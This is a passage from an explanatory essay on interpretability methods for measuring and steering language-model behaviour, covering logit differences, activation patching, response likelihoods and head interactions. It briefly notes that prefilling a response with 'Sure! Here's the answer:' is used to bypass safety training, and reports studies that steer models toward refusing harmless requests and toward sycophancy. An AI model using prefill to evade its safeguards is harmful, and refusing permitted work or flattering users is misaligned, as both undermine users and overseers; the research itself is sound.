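| Patch lowers "Rome" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 58% |
| Patch lowers "Rome", raises "the" | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Patch wipes out all preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 33% |

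Three of the patches have the same score, although one promotes the original answer, one suppresses its rival, and one makes the model write "the". The last patch is the most worrying because it destroys all the information the model had computed about either landmark, yet appears to restore 40% of the original behaviour. It gets this score because the changed prompt had put "Rome" ahead and the patch removed that lead. Reporting both logits and the top token would reveal all of these cases with almost no extra work.

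One way to depend less on a single rival is to compare the right answer with several. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told small models to answer exam questions as a "good student", an "Asian student" and so on. They looked for the components that let this one word affect the answer. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They took questions that a model answered correctly under one persona and wrongly under another, patched activations from the first run into the second, and measured

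$$\Delta_r = \Delta u_{\text{correct}} - \Delta \bar{u}_{ABCD}$$

where $\Delta u_{\text{correct}}$ is the change in the right letter's logit and $\Delta \bar{u}_{ABCD}$ is the change in the average logit of all four letters. If a patch leaves the right letter's logit alone and lowers each of the others by 2, the average falls by 1.5 and the measure is 1.5. Looking only at the right letter's logit would give zero. (Poonia and Jain call that simpler measure a "simple logit difference", although it doesn't compare two tokens.) By their measure, patching the early MLP layers and the middle attention layers had the largest effects.

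$\Delta_r$ equals three-quarters of the average change in the three logit differences between the right letter and each wrong one. The researcher therefore no longer has to choose one wrong letter for the comparison, but most of the other problems remain. The measure can't show whether the right letter's logit rose or the wrong ones' fell, and it leaves out every token other than the four letters. Poonia and Jain also check whether the right letter ends up with the highest logit of the four, which has the same limitations.

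*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a similar measure for ten levels of confidence, such as "Highly likely". The measure is the logit of the level the model originally chose minus the average logit of the other nine. The paper also reports how often the intervention changes the most probable first token, which would reveal a case like the one where "the" is the most probable token.

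A large change in a token's logit may not change the generated text. *WriteSAE* (2026) edits the running memory of a recurrent language model to raise the logit of a chosen token. For tokens that didn't fit the context, the edits moved the token up 4,039 to 17,526 places in the ranking of possible next tokens. None of these tokens appeared in the greedily decoded text, because they had started at around 17,000th place or lower. When the token started between 100th and 1,000th place, an edit of triple strength made it appear in all 300 continuations.

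Synonyms cause a different problem, because they divide the probability of one answer among several tokens. Suppose a model is describing a film review, and the next word is "positive" with probability 0.20, "favourable" with 0.15, "glowing" with 0.15 and "negative" with 0.30. The logit difference between "positive" and "negative" is −0.41, which suggests a bad review, although the favourable words have a total probability of 0.50. The remedy is to add up the probabilities in each group. In terms of logits, for a group $R$ and a group $C$, this is

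$$\log\sum_{i \in R} e^{u_i} - \log\sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

which here gives $\log(0.50/0.30)$, or 0.51.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) does this for refusals, with eight opening tokens such as "Sorry" and "cannot" in one group and eight such as "Sure" and "Here" in the other. It also repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of random groups, to check that a component affects refusal words in particular rather than having large effects on everything. However, someone still has to choose the words, and the refusal group includes "I", which could also begin "I'd be happy to help."

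Grouping doesn't help when the candidates share their first token. "New York" and "New Orleans" both begin with "New", so their logit difference at the first position is zero, however strongly the model favours one city. Numbers often share a first token too, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, scores complete numbers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that scoring a longer answer one token at a time is also limited, because each step assumes that the model has already written the earlier tokens correctly.

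### When the first token isn't the answer

If a model begins with "Sure! The answer is C", the letter appears several tokens into the response. We can still pick whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit at the first position, but the model wasn't about to write any of them there. Many benchmarks have scored models this way because it takes a single forward pass and nobody has to interpret the text.

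Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) measured how often the highest-scoring letter differs from the answer the model writes. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. To identify the written answers, they labelled 2,070 responses by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier was right on 99% of the rest, while simple string matching was right 55% of the time.

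For Llama 2, the mismatch rate on these questions fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Many of the mismatches were refusals, since the smallest model declined about half the questions, but a considerable share were unrelated to refusal. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start its answer with a single letter, reduced the mismatch rate for all but one model.

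For five of the six models, showing an example of the format, a dummy question with the answer "C", gave worse results than the strictest instruction. The largest Llama 2 model then had C as its highest-scoring letter about 85% of the time, up from 32% with the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Anyone who treated the example as a counterfactual input and looked only at first tokens would have concluded that it had greatly changed the model's opinions.

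The researchers also tested the models on MMLU. The smallest Llama 2 model's first-token answer differed from its written answer on 51.4% of the questions, yet its accuracy was 34.9% by one method and 41.0% by the other. Two methods can thus give similar average accuracy while disagreeing on half the questions. This matters for patching, which usually compares the same example before and after a change.

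In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024), many of the same researchers then tested which kind of answer is more stable. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words, shuffled the options, and added new options such as "I don't know". For most of these changes, they measured the entropy of a model's answers, which is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if it is evenly split between two. Shuffling the options had the largest effect.

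| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy of first-token answers (options shuffled) | Entropy of written answers (options shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Mistral usually began its responses with an answer letter, so the answer read from its first token was about as stable as its written answer. In the other three models, the written answers were clearly more stable. Part of the problem was the position of the token being read, because Llama 2 starts its responses with a space and Gemma often starts with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

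Stability isn't always good, though. The smaller Llama 2 model refused all 895 "moral scenarios" questions, so its written answers showed no bias towards any option by the researchers' measure.

### Putting the answer first

The problem isn't limited to these older models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's top first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Even a valid letter can mislead, because a response may begin "A possible answer could be C". But among the four answer letters, the one with the highest logit was correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A logit difference can therefore be a good measure of what information the model has about the answer at that point, even when it poorly predicts what the model will write.

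Cappelletti and colleagues address this problem by writing the start of the response for the model. After "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", Llama's top token was a valid letter 99.3% of the time, and accuracy among the letters rose to 68.4%. The same opening worked less well for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, raising the share of valid letters from 10.7% to 41.2%.

The opening also helped little in a different setting. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) had ten open models simulate 32 million answers to political surveys and compared eight ways of extracting an answer. It summed the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same option, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. Compared with plain first-token probabilities, starting the response with "My answer is" improved the match with people's real votes in the 2016 US election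 by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, while forcing the model to write out one of the valid options in full improved it by 0.148.

They also checked whether a model gave the same answer when they reordered the options or replaced their text with letters. The largest models scored 0.27 (1 is perfect agreement) with first-token probabilities, 0.32 with the fixed opening, and 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own text. They judge models by how well they match people, so they don't measure mismatch directly. But if a first-token answer changes this much with the layout of the options, a change in it is weak evidence that anything else in the prompt mattered.

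Fixing the opening of a response is an intervention that can change the rest of it. For example, a model that would have refused a request may comply if its response already begins "Sure! Here's the answer:", which is why people use this technique to try to bypass safety training. A logit difference measured after a fixed opening shows how the model continues from that opening, which may not be how it would have answered on its own.

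A single-token logit comparison misses even more when a model reasons before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures confidence with first-token probabilities, but notes that they don't give the probability of the final answer line a model writes after working through a problem.

### Forcing a different first token

These comparisons don't show whether the first token affects the final answer, because both come from the same model. To test that, one can force the model to start with a different token and let it continue normally. Kim and No (2026) did this in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, while looking for ways to make models try more varied solutions in training. For each maths problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to begin with a token of a given rank, and checked the final answer.

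The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Probability of the top first token | Probability of the 20th | Correct with the top token | Correct with the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
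| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 almost always begins with its most probable token, which is about three million times as probable as the 20th most probable (a logit difference of about 15). But starting with one rather than the other changes correctness by only 0.03 percentage points. The largest drop in correctness across the nine model and dataset combinations was 6.3 points, for Qwen3.6-27B. Most of these first tokens are words such as "First", "Let" or "To", and a solution that begins with "Convert" can reach the same result.

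The version of Gemma 4 without instruction tuning had a much weaker preference for the top token, but its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the top token to 55.30% with the 20th, so the probability of an opening was some indication of its quality. Training seems to have made the instruction-tuned model's preference far stronger while removing most of its connection with correctness, although Kim and No can't say which stage of training was responsible.

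The first token still affects the text. When the researchers removed it from each solution and compared the rest, solutions that began with the 20th token were more varied in meaning than ordinary samples, and solutions from a mix of 20 openings were more varied still. Had they been studying style or the choice of method, the first token might have mattered a great deal. Unlike most open-ended tasks, maths problems have a fixed right answer that many different texts can reach, so the result can't show that openings are unimportant in an essay. It does show that the strength of a model's preference between two openings doesn't necessarily indicate how much the choice matters.

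### The first words of a refusal

Refusals are the most promising behaviour to predict from the opening of a response, because models tend to phrase them in a few standard ways. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method that adds up the probabilities of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" at the start of the response. This estimates the chance of a refusal without generating any text, which is useful for screening large numbers of prompts.

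*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checks a first-token marker of refusal against full responses to open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The marker was "I" for Llama-3.1-8B and "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. In both models, the large majority of refusals began with a marker token, and almost none of the helpful answers did. Llama's helpful answers most often began with "The" or "To".

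The same work found that the results depend heavily on the question format. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter abruptly moved ahead of the other letters in the models' middle layers, whether or not the model would refuse the open-ended version. With open-ended questions, the tendency to refuse grew gradually across the layers. Comparing letters would therefore suggest that the model answers questions it would refuse in ordinary conversation.

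A marker can also cover most refusals and still distinguish them poorly from other responses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" to measure how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals among responses to 11,000 prompts. But the log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample, so in nearly a quarter of comparisons between a refused prompt and an answered one, "I can't" was more likely after the answered prompt. Some of the errors may come from the definition of refusal, which included responses that redirect the user or decline only part of a request, since these can begin in many ways.

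*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a milder kind of refusal, in which a model hedges instead of inventing an answer. The paper identifies a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's activations that promotes the opening words of these hedges, and the ten tokens it promotes most are all versions of "as". Since a hedging opener shows a tendency to hedge but doesn't guarantee that the full response will, the paper reports a judge model's verdict on the full response alongside the rate of hedging first tokens.

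### When the measure is sound

A single-token logit comparison is sound when the behaviour is a choice between two known tokens, or two groups of tokens, at a known position. For example, it suits the choice between an opening bracket and a full stop when the bracket is the start of a citation. The two candidates should also be the most probable tokens in the unpatched runs, and the two prompts should differ enough to keep the score's denominator stable. If a third token might win, or a patch might damage the model, researchers should also report the separate logits and the top token.

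When the token is only a proxy for a longer behaviour, researchers have to check the connection against complete responses. They should do this for both the original and the changed prompt, because the change may alter the connection. The example with the dummy answer "C" altered it by shifting the first-token answers much more than the written ones. A refusal marker that works on open-ended questions can also fail when the prompt asks for a letter as the answer.

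A patch can also break the connection, so the text generated after it needs checking. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this for maths problems. If a patch lowers the probability of the answer "18" from 0.90 to 0.05, the paper records an effect of 17, which is the drop divided by the probability after the patch. This measures only how much less likely "18" has become. To find out what the model writes instead, the paper also lets it continue from the patched activation and classifies the output.

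## Can the likelihood of a whole response replace the single token?

No single next token shows whether a response is in verse, but a model also assigns a probability to every complete text, so one can compare a finished verse response with a finished prose response to see which the model is more likely to write.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

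$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the sequence log-probability. If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.08 and sequence log-probability −2.53.

Nothing needs to be sampled. The experimenter feeds in the prompt followed by the response, and a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. This is called teacher forcing, because each step continues from the given text, whatever the model would have written itself. A fixed text that serves this purpose is a reference response. With two of them, the quantity of interest is the margin:

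$$M = \log P(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p) - \log P(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p)$$

The verse response is $e^M$ times as probable as the prose one. If each response is one token long, $M$ is the logit difference.

Two candidate tokens at the same position share a softmax denominator, which cancels when their log-probabilities are subtracted. Each model component therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, whatever the other components do. But once two responses diverge, the model scores their later tokens in different contexts, each with its own denominator. The difference in log-likelihood then depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary at each later position, and a component's effect on it depends on the other components.

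### Scoring a complete number

Short answers are the easiest case. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, published in September 2026, has two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, read the value of a bar and reply with an integer. Suppose the bar reaches 45 in the original chart and 40 in a changed one. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, both answers begin with "4", so the first token can't distinguish them. In the margin, the probability of that "4" appears in both sums and cancels:

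$$\log P(\text{"45"}) - \log P(\text{"40"}) = \log P(\text{"5"} \mid \text{"4"}) - \log P(\text{"0"} \mid \text{"4"})$$

The comparison moves to the second digit without anyone having to choose that position. If the answers are 40 and 35, both digits count.

Each margin is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. The paper rescales it as in a patching score based on logit differences, so that the changed chart scores 0 and the original chart scores 1. Suppose the margin is 6 on the original chart and −4 on the changed one. If copying in some activations from the original raises the margin on the changed chart to 4, the patch has closed 80% of the gap.

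In one experiment, the two charts differed only in the height of one bar, by one axis tick. Copying the activations for the area around the bar's top, where the images differed, restored 78% of the gap in Qwen and 94% in InternVL. Copying those for the body of the bar, which looked the same in both images, restored 33% and 49%, although the body covered more than twice as many image tokens. The body still had some effect, presumably because the part of the model that processes the image had already mixed in information from neighbouring areas.

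Likelihood works well here because each chart has one correct answer, which serves as the reference. An essay prompt has no single correct answer to use this way. The paper keeps only charts for which both models answer correctly before and after the change, so its results don't cover misreadings.

### From a pair of prompts to a ranking of heads

Generative Causal Mediation, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, takes its references from the model itself. It is used to find the attention heads through which an instruction such as "talk in verse" shapes a long response, and then steer them. The method has five steps.

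1. **Write pairs of prompts.** There are 50 pairs for each of three behaviours. For verse, GPT-4o supplied questions without an objective answer, and the instruction asks for either prose or verse. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the user presents a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. For refusal, one word turns a harmless request into a harmful one.
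2. **Collect a response to each prompt.** The model writes these by greedy decoding, and they are about 128 tokens long. A judge model confirms that the behaviour is present in one response and absent from the other.
3. **Patch one head.** The model runs on the prose prompt with the output of a single attention head replaced by its value from the verse prompt. The experimenter scores both responses in this altered run.
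4. **Rank the heads.** The experimenter repeats this for every head, averages over the 50 pairs, and sorts the heads by how strongly they favour the verse response.
5. **Steer.** The experimenter alters the top few per cent of heads together and lets the model write.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues presented an earlier version of the work, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, at a workshop in July 2025. It explains why the third step uses probabilities. Verdicts from a person or a judge model are coarse, and they take a lot of work to collect. In a model with 1,600 heads, testing 50 pairs would produce 80,000 patched essays to read. Most of them would probably get the same verdict as before, because patching one head rarely turns prose into verse. The margin can register a much smaller shift.

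Suppose the two responses have these log-probabilities on the prose prompt:

| Run | Verse response | Prose response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| One head patched | −52 | −41 | −11 |

The patch raises the margin by 9. Of this, 8 comes from the verse response becoming more probable and 1 from the prose response becoming less so. The ratio of verse to prose probability grows by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100, but the prose response is still about 60,000 times as probable as the verse one. A head can therefore score very well even though patching it would leave the model writing prose.

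The formula in the paper contains only the patched margin, −11 in this example, and never subtracts the unpatched −20. This looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect the ranking. Let $M_i(h)$ be the margin for pair $i$ with head $h$ patched, and $M_i^0$ the unpatched margin. The average change over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[M_i(h) - M_i^0\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(h) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i^0$$

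and the last term is the same for every head. If three heads have patched margins of −11, −18 and −23, their effects are +9, +2 and −3, in the same order.

The omission does make the scores harder to interpret. A head with no effect scores −20 rather than zero, so a reader can't tell from −23 alone that the third head pushed the model *away* from verse. The omission would also put the third head first if heads were ranked by absolute score, as they are in some patching studies.

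### A gradient in place of thousands of runs

Patching every head separately is slow. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as a linear approximation. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then computes the gradient of the margin in the prose run, which is the rate at which the margin would change if each activation changed slightly. If $z$ is a head's output, the estimated effect of the patch is

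$$\nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{verse}} - z_{\text{prose}})$$

Suppose the head's output is a single number, 2 on the prose prompt and 5 on the verse prompt, and each extra unit raises the margin by 3. The estimate is $3 \times (5 - 2) = 9$.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, as the original value minus the contrasting one, which gives −9 in this example. Read literally, their formula would put the heads that push hardest towards prose at the top of a ranking for verse. Nanda subtracts the current value from its replacement, as do Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of the method's errors. The reversed sign is most likely a slip in the write-up, because heads chosen by the gradient steered the models just as well as heads chosen by full patching. That would be very surprising if the ranking had been upside down.

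The shortcut needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 small, the approximation was good for the outputs of heads but poor for the running vector that all the layers revise, because replacing that entire vector is too large a change for a linear approximation to be accurate.

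Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the gradient can miss an important component. One is saturated attention. If a head already places 99.9% of its attention on one word, a slight nudge changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect the head to another word. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the margin by 10 directly but lowers it by 8 through later layers, for a true effect of 2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is zero.

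They reduce the error from saturation by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, each time blocking one layer's contribution to the gradient. Saturation mainly affects the vectors that decide where a head attends, and Generative Causal Mediation patches what a head outputs, so the simple version should work fairly well for it. Even so, it makes sense to use the shortcut as both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues recommend, by shortlisting components with it and then patching the best ones properly.

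### Did the chosen heads steer the text?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their rankings on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. One baseline chose heads at random. Another used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a head's activations which of the two kinds of response the model was just given. A probe can find a head whose activations distinguish verse even if that head doesn't affect whether the model writes it.

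The researchers steered each choice of heads in three ways. They added the average difference between the two prompts' activations, replaced the heads' values with their averages from the contrasting prompts, or trained a small edit to produce the contrasting responses. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. One human annotator checked about 200 examples of each kind of judgement and agreed with the model on 82% of the fluency and sycophancy judgements and just over 95% of the verse judgements.

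| Method of choosing heads | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Patching each head | 0.40 |
| Gradient approximation | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Switching each head off | 0.26 |

These rates are low partly because they average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of which worked badly. At the better settings, the success rate reached at least 80% with at most 5% of the heads, except for refusal in SOLAR.

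The last row is a variant that sets a head's output to zero instead of replacing it with its value from the verse prompt. It may have done badly because it runs on the prose prompt, which contains no instruction to write verse, so the heads have no such instruction to carry. Zeroing a head there can show that it supports prose, but steering needs heads that can push the model toward verse.

Individual results varied a lot around the six-point lead over probes. Probes had the highest mean in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method. When the researchers overwrote heads in SOLAR, probes scored 0.33 to patching's 0.13 for verse, and 0.61 to 0.46 for sycophancy. The choice of heads also mattered less with the trained edit, where a variant of the method significantly beat a baseline in 44% of comparisons, compared with 94% when the researchers added the average difference.

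All these results come from the same 50 pairs that the researchers used to find the heads and build the steering vectors. On prompts from other datasets, success ranged from 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. Sycophancy had looked like the easiest behaviour on the original prompts. Steering a random 3% of Qwen's heads gave 100% success there, so the task hardly tested the ranking of heads. The new sycophancy prompts had experts stating opinions about language research, and the vector may have transferred poorly because it captured something specific to the original haiku critiques.

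For some models and behaviours, steering every head at once worked about as well as steering only the highly ranked ones, on both new and original prompts. It sometimes made the text less fluent or relevant, so a short list of heads can still be useful. But because steering can work without the ranking, its success is weak evidence that the ranking found the heads responsible for a behaviour. Comparing the ranked heads with an equal number of random heads gives better evidence. For verse in Qwen and OLMo, this comparison usually favoured the ranked heads when the researchers steered by adding the average difference.

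### What else can move the margin

A margin between two long texts can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, such as the lengths of the texts, because every additional token makes a text less probable. Subtracting the unpatched margin removes the initial difference, but a patch can still affect long and short texts differently. Suppose a patch makes all the model's predictions slightly less certain, which lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.1. A refusal of 30 tokens loses 3 and a helpful answer of 130 tokens loses 13, so the margin moves by 10 in favour of refusal. This is larger than the effect of 9 in the earlier example, even though the patch only made the predictions less certain.

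Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens fixes this case, but it also gives less weight to the tokens that matter. The first three words may make a response a refusal, and a long, polite explanation may follow. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't divide by length. Keeping both responses at around 128 tokens would limit the effect of length, although a refusal may well end sooner than a set of instructions.

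Topic words are harder to deal with. For the prompts about planting a bomb and planting a flower, the contrasting response both refuses and mentions bombs. It might begin "I can't help you plant a bomb." With the flower prompt, the words before "bomb" might have a total log-probability of −18 and "bomb" itself −10, because the prompt has nothing to do with bombs. Patching a head that only carries the noun from the bomb prompt could then raise "bomb" to −2 and the margin by 8, without making the model any more likely to begin with "I can't help you".

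Averaging over 50 pairs doesn't remove this error. A head that carries whichever noun the prompt contains will raise the margin in every pair, even though each pair has a different noun. Steering that head would probably work poorly, because the average of 50 different nouns contains little about any of them, but the head would still rank high. The verse pairs, in which both responses answer the same question, are much safer, and so are the haiku pairs.

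One remedy is to keep the topic fixed and use as the reference a refusal to help plant a flower. Another is to report how much each token contributed to the change. In one of the paper's examples, a steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace on the grounds that the speech might glorify violence. This counts as a success because the steering was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, but it also suggests that the steering introduced the idea of violence along with the refusal.

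With essays and poems, the largest problem is that nearly all good responses match neither reference. A log-probability of −60 is a probability of about $10^{-26}$, so even if the model were certain to write verse, it would almost certainly write a different poem. Suppose a patch raises the overall chance of verse from 1% to 90% but makes the model favour rhymed couplets. If the reference poem doesn't rhyme, it could become *less* probable, making the head look unhelpful. Another head might score well only because it makes river imagery more likely and the reference happens to contain some. Coincidences like this average out over fifty pairs, but the effect of a feature that most of the reference poems share does not. Using several references in different forms for each prompt would make the ranking depend less on any one of them.

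### Scoring a fixed text and letting the model write

Teacher forcing can also make later tokens less informative about the prompt's effect. After "River without end, time flows", a model is likely to continue in verse even if the prompt asked for prose, because the text so far is verse. The instruction probably affects the first few tokens most, and much of the rest of the sum reflects how well later tokens fit the earlier lines. Scoring the whole response can therefore be close to scoring only its opening, even though the sum includes every token.

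Scoring a fixed text also can't show what a damaged model would write. Suppose a patch lowers the log-probability of the verse response from −60 to −70 and that of the prose response from −40 to −60. The margin rises by 10, from −20 to −10, which is better than the 9 in the earlier example, although both responses have become far less probable. The model might now write a shopping list or repeat one word. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would show the drop, but only generated text would show what the model writes instead. The last step of Generative Causal Mediation matters for this reason, since the model writes freely and a judge reads the result.

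Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, avoid some of these problems by comparing single tokens throughout a response. They study how a steering vector for refusal takes effect inside a model, so they run the same prompt with and without the vector. The model first writes a response with steering. At each position in that response, the researchers measure the logit difference between the token that the steered model ranks first and the token that the unsteered model ranks first.

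Suppose the steered response to a harmless question is "I cannot help with that." At the start, the researchers might compare "I" with "Sure". They then supply "I" to both runs and compare each run's next favoured token, perhaps "cannot" and "can". After "I cannot", both runs probably favour "help", so they skip that position because it can't be used to measure the effect of steering. They average over the remaining positions, then repeat the procedure along the unsteered response.

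At each position the two candidates share a context, so the softmax denominator cancels again. Skipping the positions where the runs agree also keeps a long, predictable ending from outweighing a decisive opening. By this measure, 8% to 11% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect in three models. Cheng and colleagues found these connections with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten steering strengths instead of using the gradient at one point.

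The average still weights a trivial choice between "the" and "a" the same as the choice between "I" and "Sure". The important choices are easy to recognise in refusals, but in verse a change in word order might matter more than a change of noun, and the average would not reflect that. The method also still measures likelihood on a fixed text, even though the steered model generated that text.

### When heads depend on one another

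Generative Causal Mediation scores heads one at a time and then steers many of them together. That would be safe if their effects added up. The next table shows the margin in two hypothetical models, depending on which of two heads take their values from the verse prompt.

| Heads with verse values | Model that needs both heads | Model that needs either head |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −20 | −20 |
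| A only | −20 | 5 |
| B only | −20 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

In the model that needs both heads, patching either one alone does nothing, so ranking heads by their individual effects would discard the pair that produces the verse. In the model where either head is enough, each appears to contribute 25, but patching both still gives only 25. These results reverse if we start from the verse run and replace one head with its value from the prose prompt. Each head then looks essential in the first model and useless in the second.

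Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities. Putting a head's value into the other run measures what the head does alone. Removing it from its own run measures the same thing plus an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{head only}} - Y_{\text{rest only}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

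$Y$ is the output measure, here the margin. "Rest" means everything that carries information around the head, including the other heads in its layer. If we treat head B as the rest, the interaction is $5 + 20 + 20 - 20 = 25$ when the model needs both heads and $5 - 5 - 5 - 20 = -25$ when either one is enough.

Interactions of both kinds occur in GPT-2 small when it predicts which of two people received a book. One head that copies the right name raises the logit difference by 2.58 on its own, but removing it from an intact run lowers the difference by only 0.29. Nine other heads, which help detect that a name has appeared twice, do almost nothing on their own. All nine are among the top 26 heads when heads are ranked by how much removing each one lowers the logit difference, but only one is when they are ranked by the effect of each head on its own.

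Generative Causal Mediation puts a head's value from the verse run into the prose run, so it measures what each head does alone. It is therefore likely to miss heads like those nine, which matter only in combination. The gradient approximation is likely to miss them too, because it treats every effect as additive.

Groups of heads also interact. Earlier research identified 26 heads as the mechanism for the task with the two names. Replacing the outputs of those 26 with values from a prompt about other people lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the other 118 heads, which help the model when the 26 are intact but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are replaced.

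The interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, the two directions of patching ranked the heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. When the second prompt used different names and repeated none of them, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Very similar prompts aren't always better, though. If the second prompt only swaps the two names, the correlation is 0.92, but both rankings miss some of the heads that detect repetition, because the second prompt still repeats a name.

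These experiments all used single tokens. The prompts for verse and prose differ by one word, but that word changes the entire response, so their activations may not be close. A researcher can check this by patching in both directions and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings disagree, the remaining option is to patch groups of heads.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* tests one such combination. Suppose a bar shows 20. A taller bar on the same axis would show 25, the original bar on an axis with doubled values would show 40, and the taller bar on the doubled axis would show 50. The experimenter copies the activations for the taller bar from one chart and those for the doubled axis from another, then scores all four numbers as complete answers, which would reveal whether the patch favoured some third value. InternVL ranked the combined answer first in 99.6% of cases. Qwen did so in 90.8%,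 and in 99.6% when both sets of activations came from a single chart with both changes, so the activations' effect in Qwen depended partly on the chart they came from. An essay has no fixed set of four answers to score, so the comparable test is to patch the whole group and read what the model writes.

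## How can sampled responses to two prompts be compared?

Sampling responses from a model can reveal effects that scoring a fixed text misses, but sampled responses also vary by chance. Suppose a user asks for a critique of a poem, and adding "I wrote this" raises the share of responses that open with praise from 40% to 70%. A researcher who samples one response per prompt will see the expected change, from no praise to praise, 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). If the edit had no effect, the same change would still appear 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). One pair of responses is therefore very weak evidence, and the researcher needs to sample many responses to each prompt.

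### Counting a behaviour

Suppose the researcher draws 30 responses per prompt, as CHIVE does, and finds praise in 12 responses to the first prompt and 21 to the second. The rates are 0.40 and 0.70, and the difference is 0.30. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if one repeated the whole experiment, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.12$$

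The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.06 to 0.54. It excludes zero, so the edit probably made praise more common. But the true increase could be small or very large, and halving the standard error would take 120 responses per prompt. The interval also applies only to this poem and this wording of the request.

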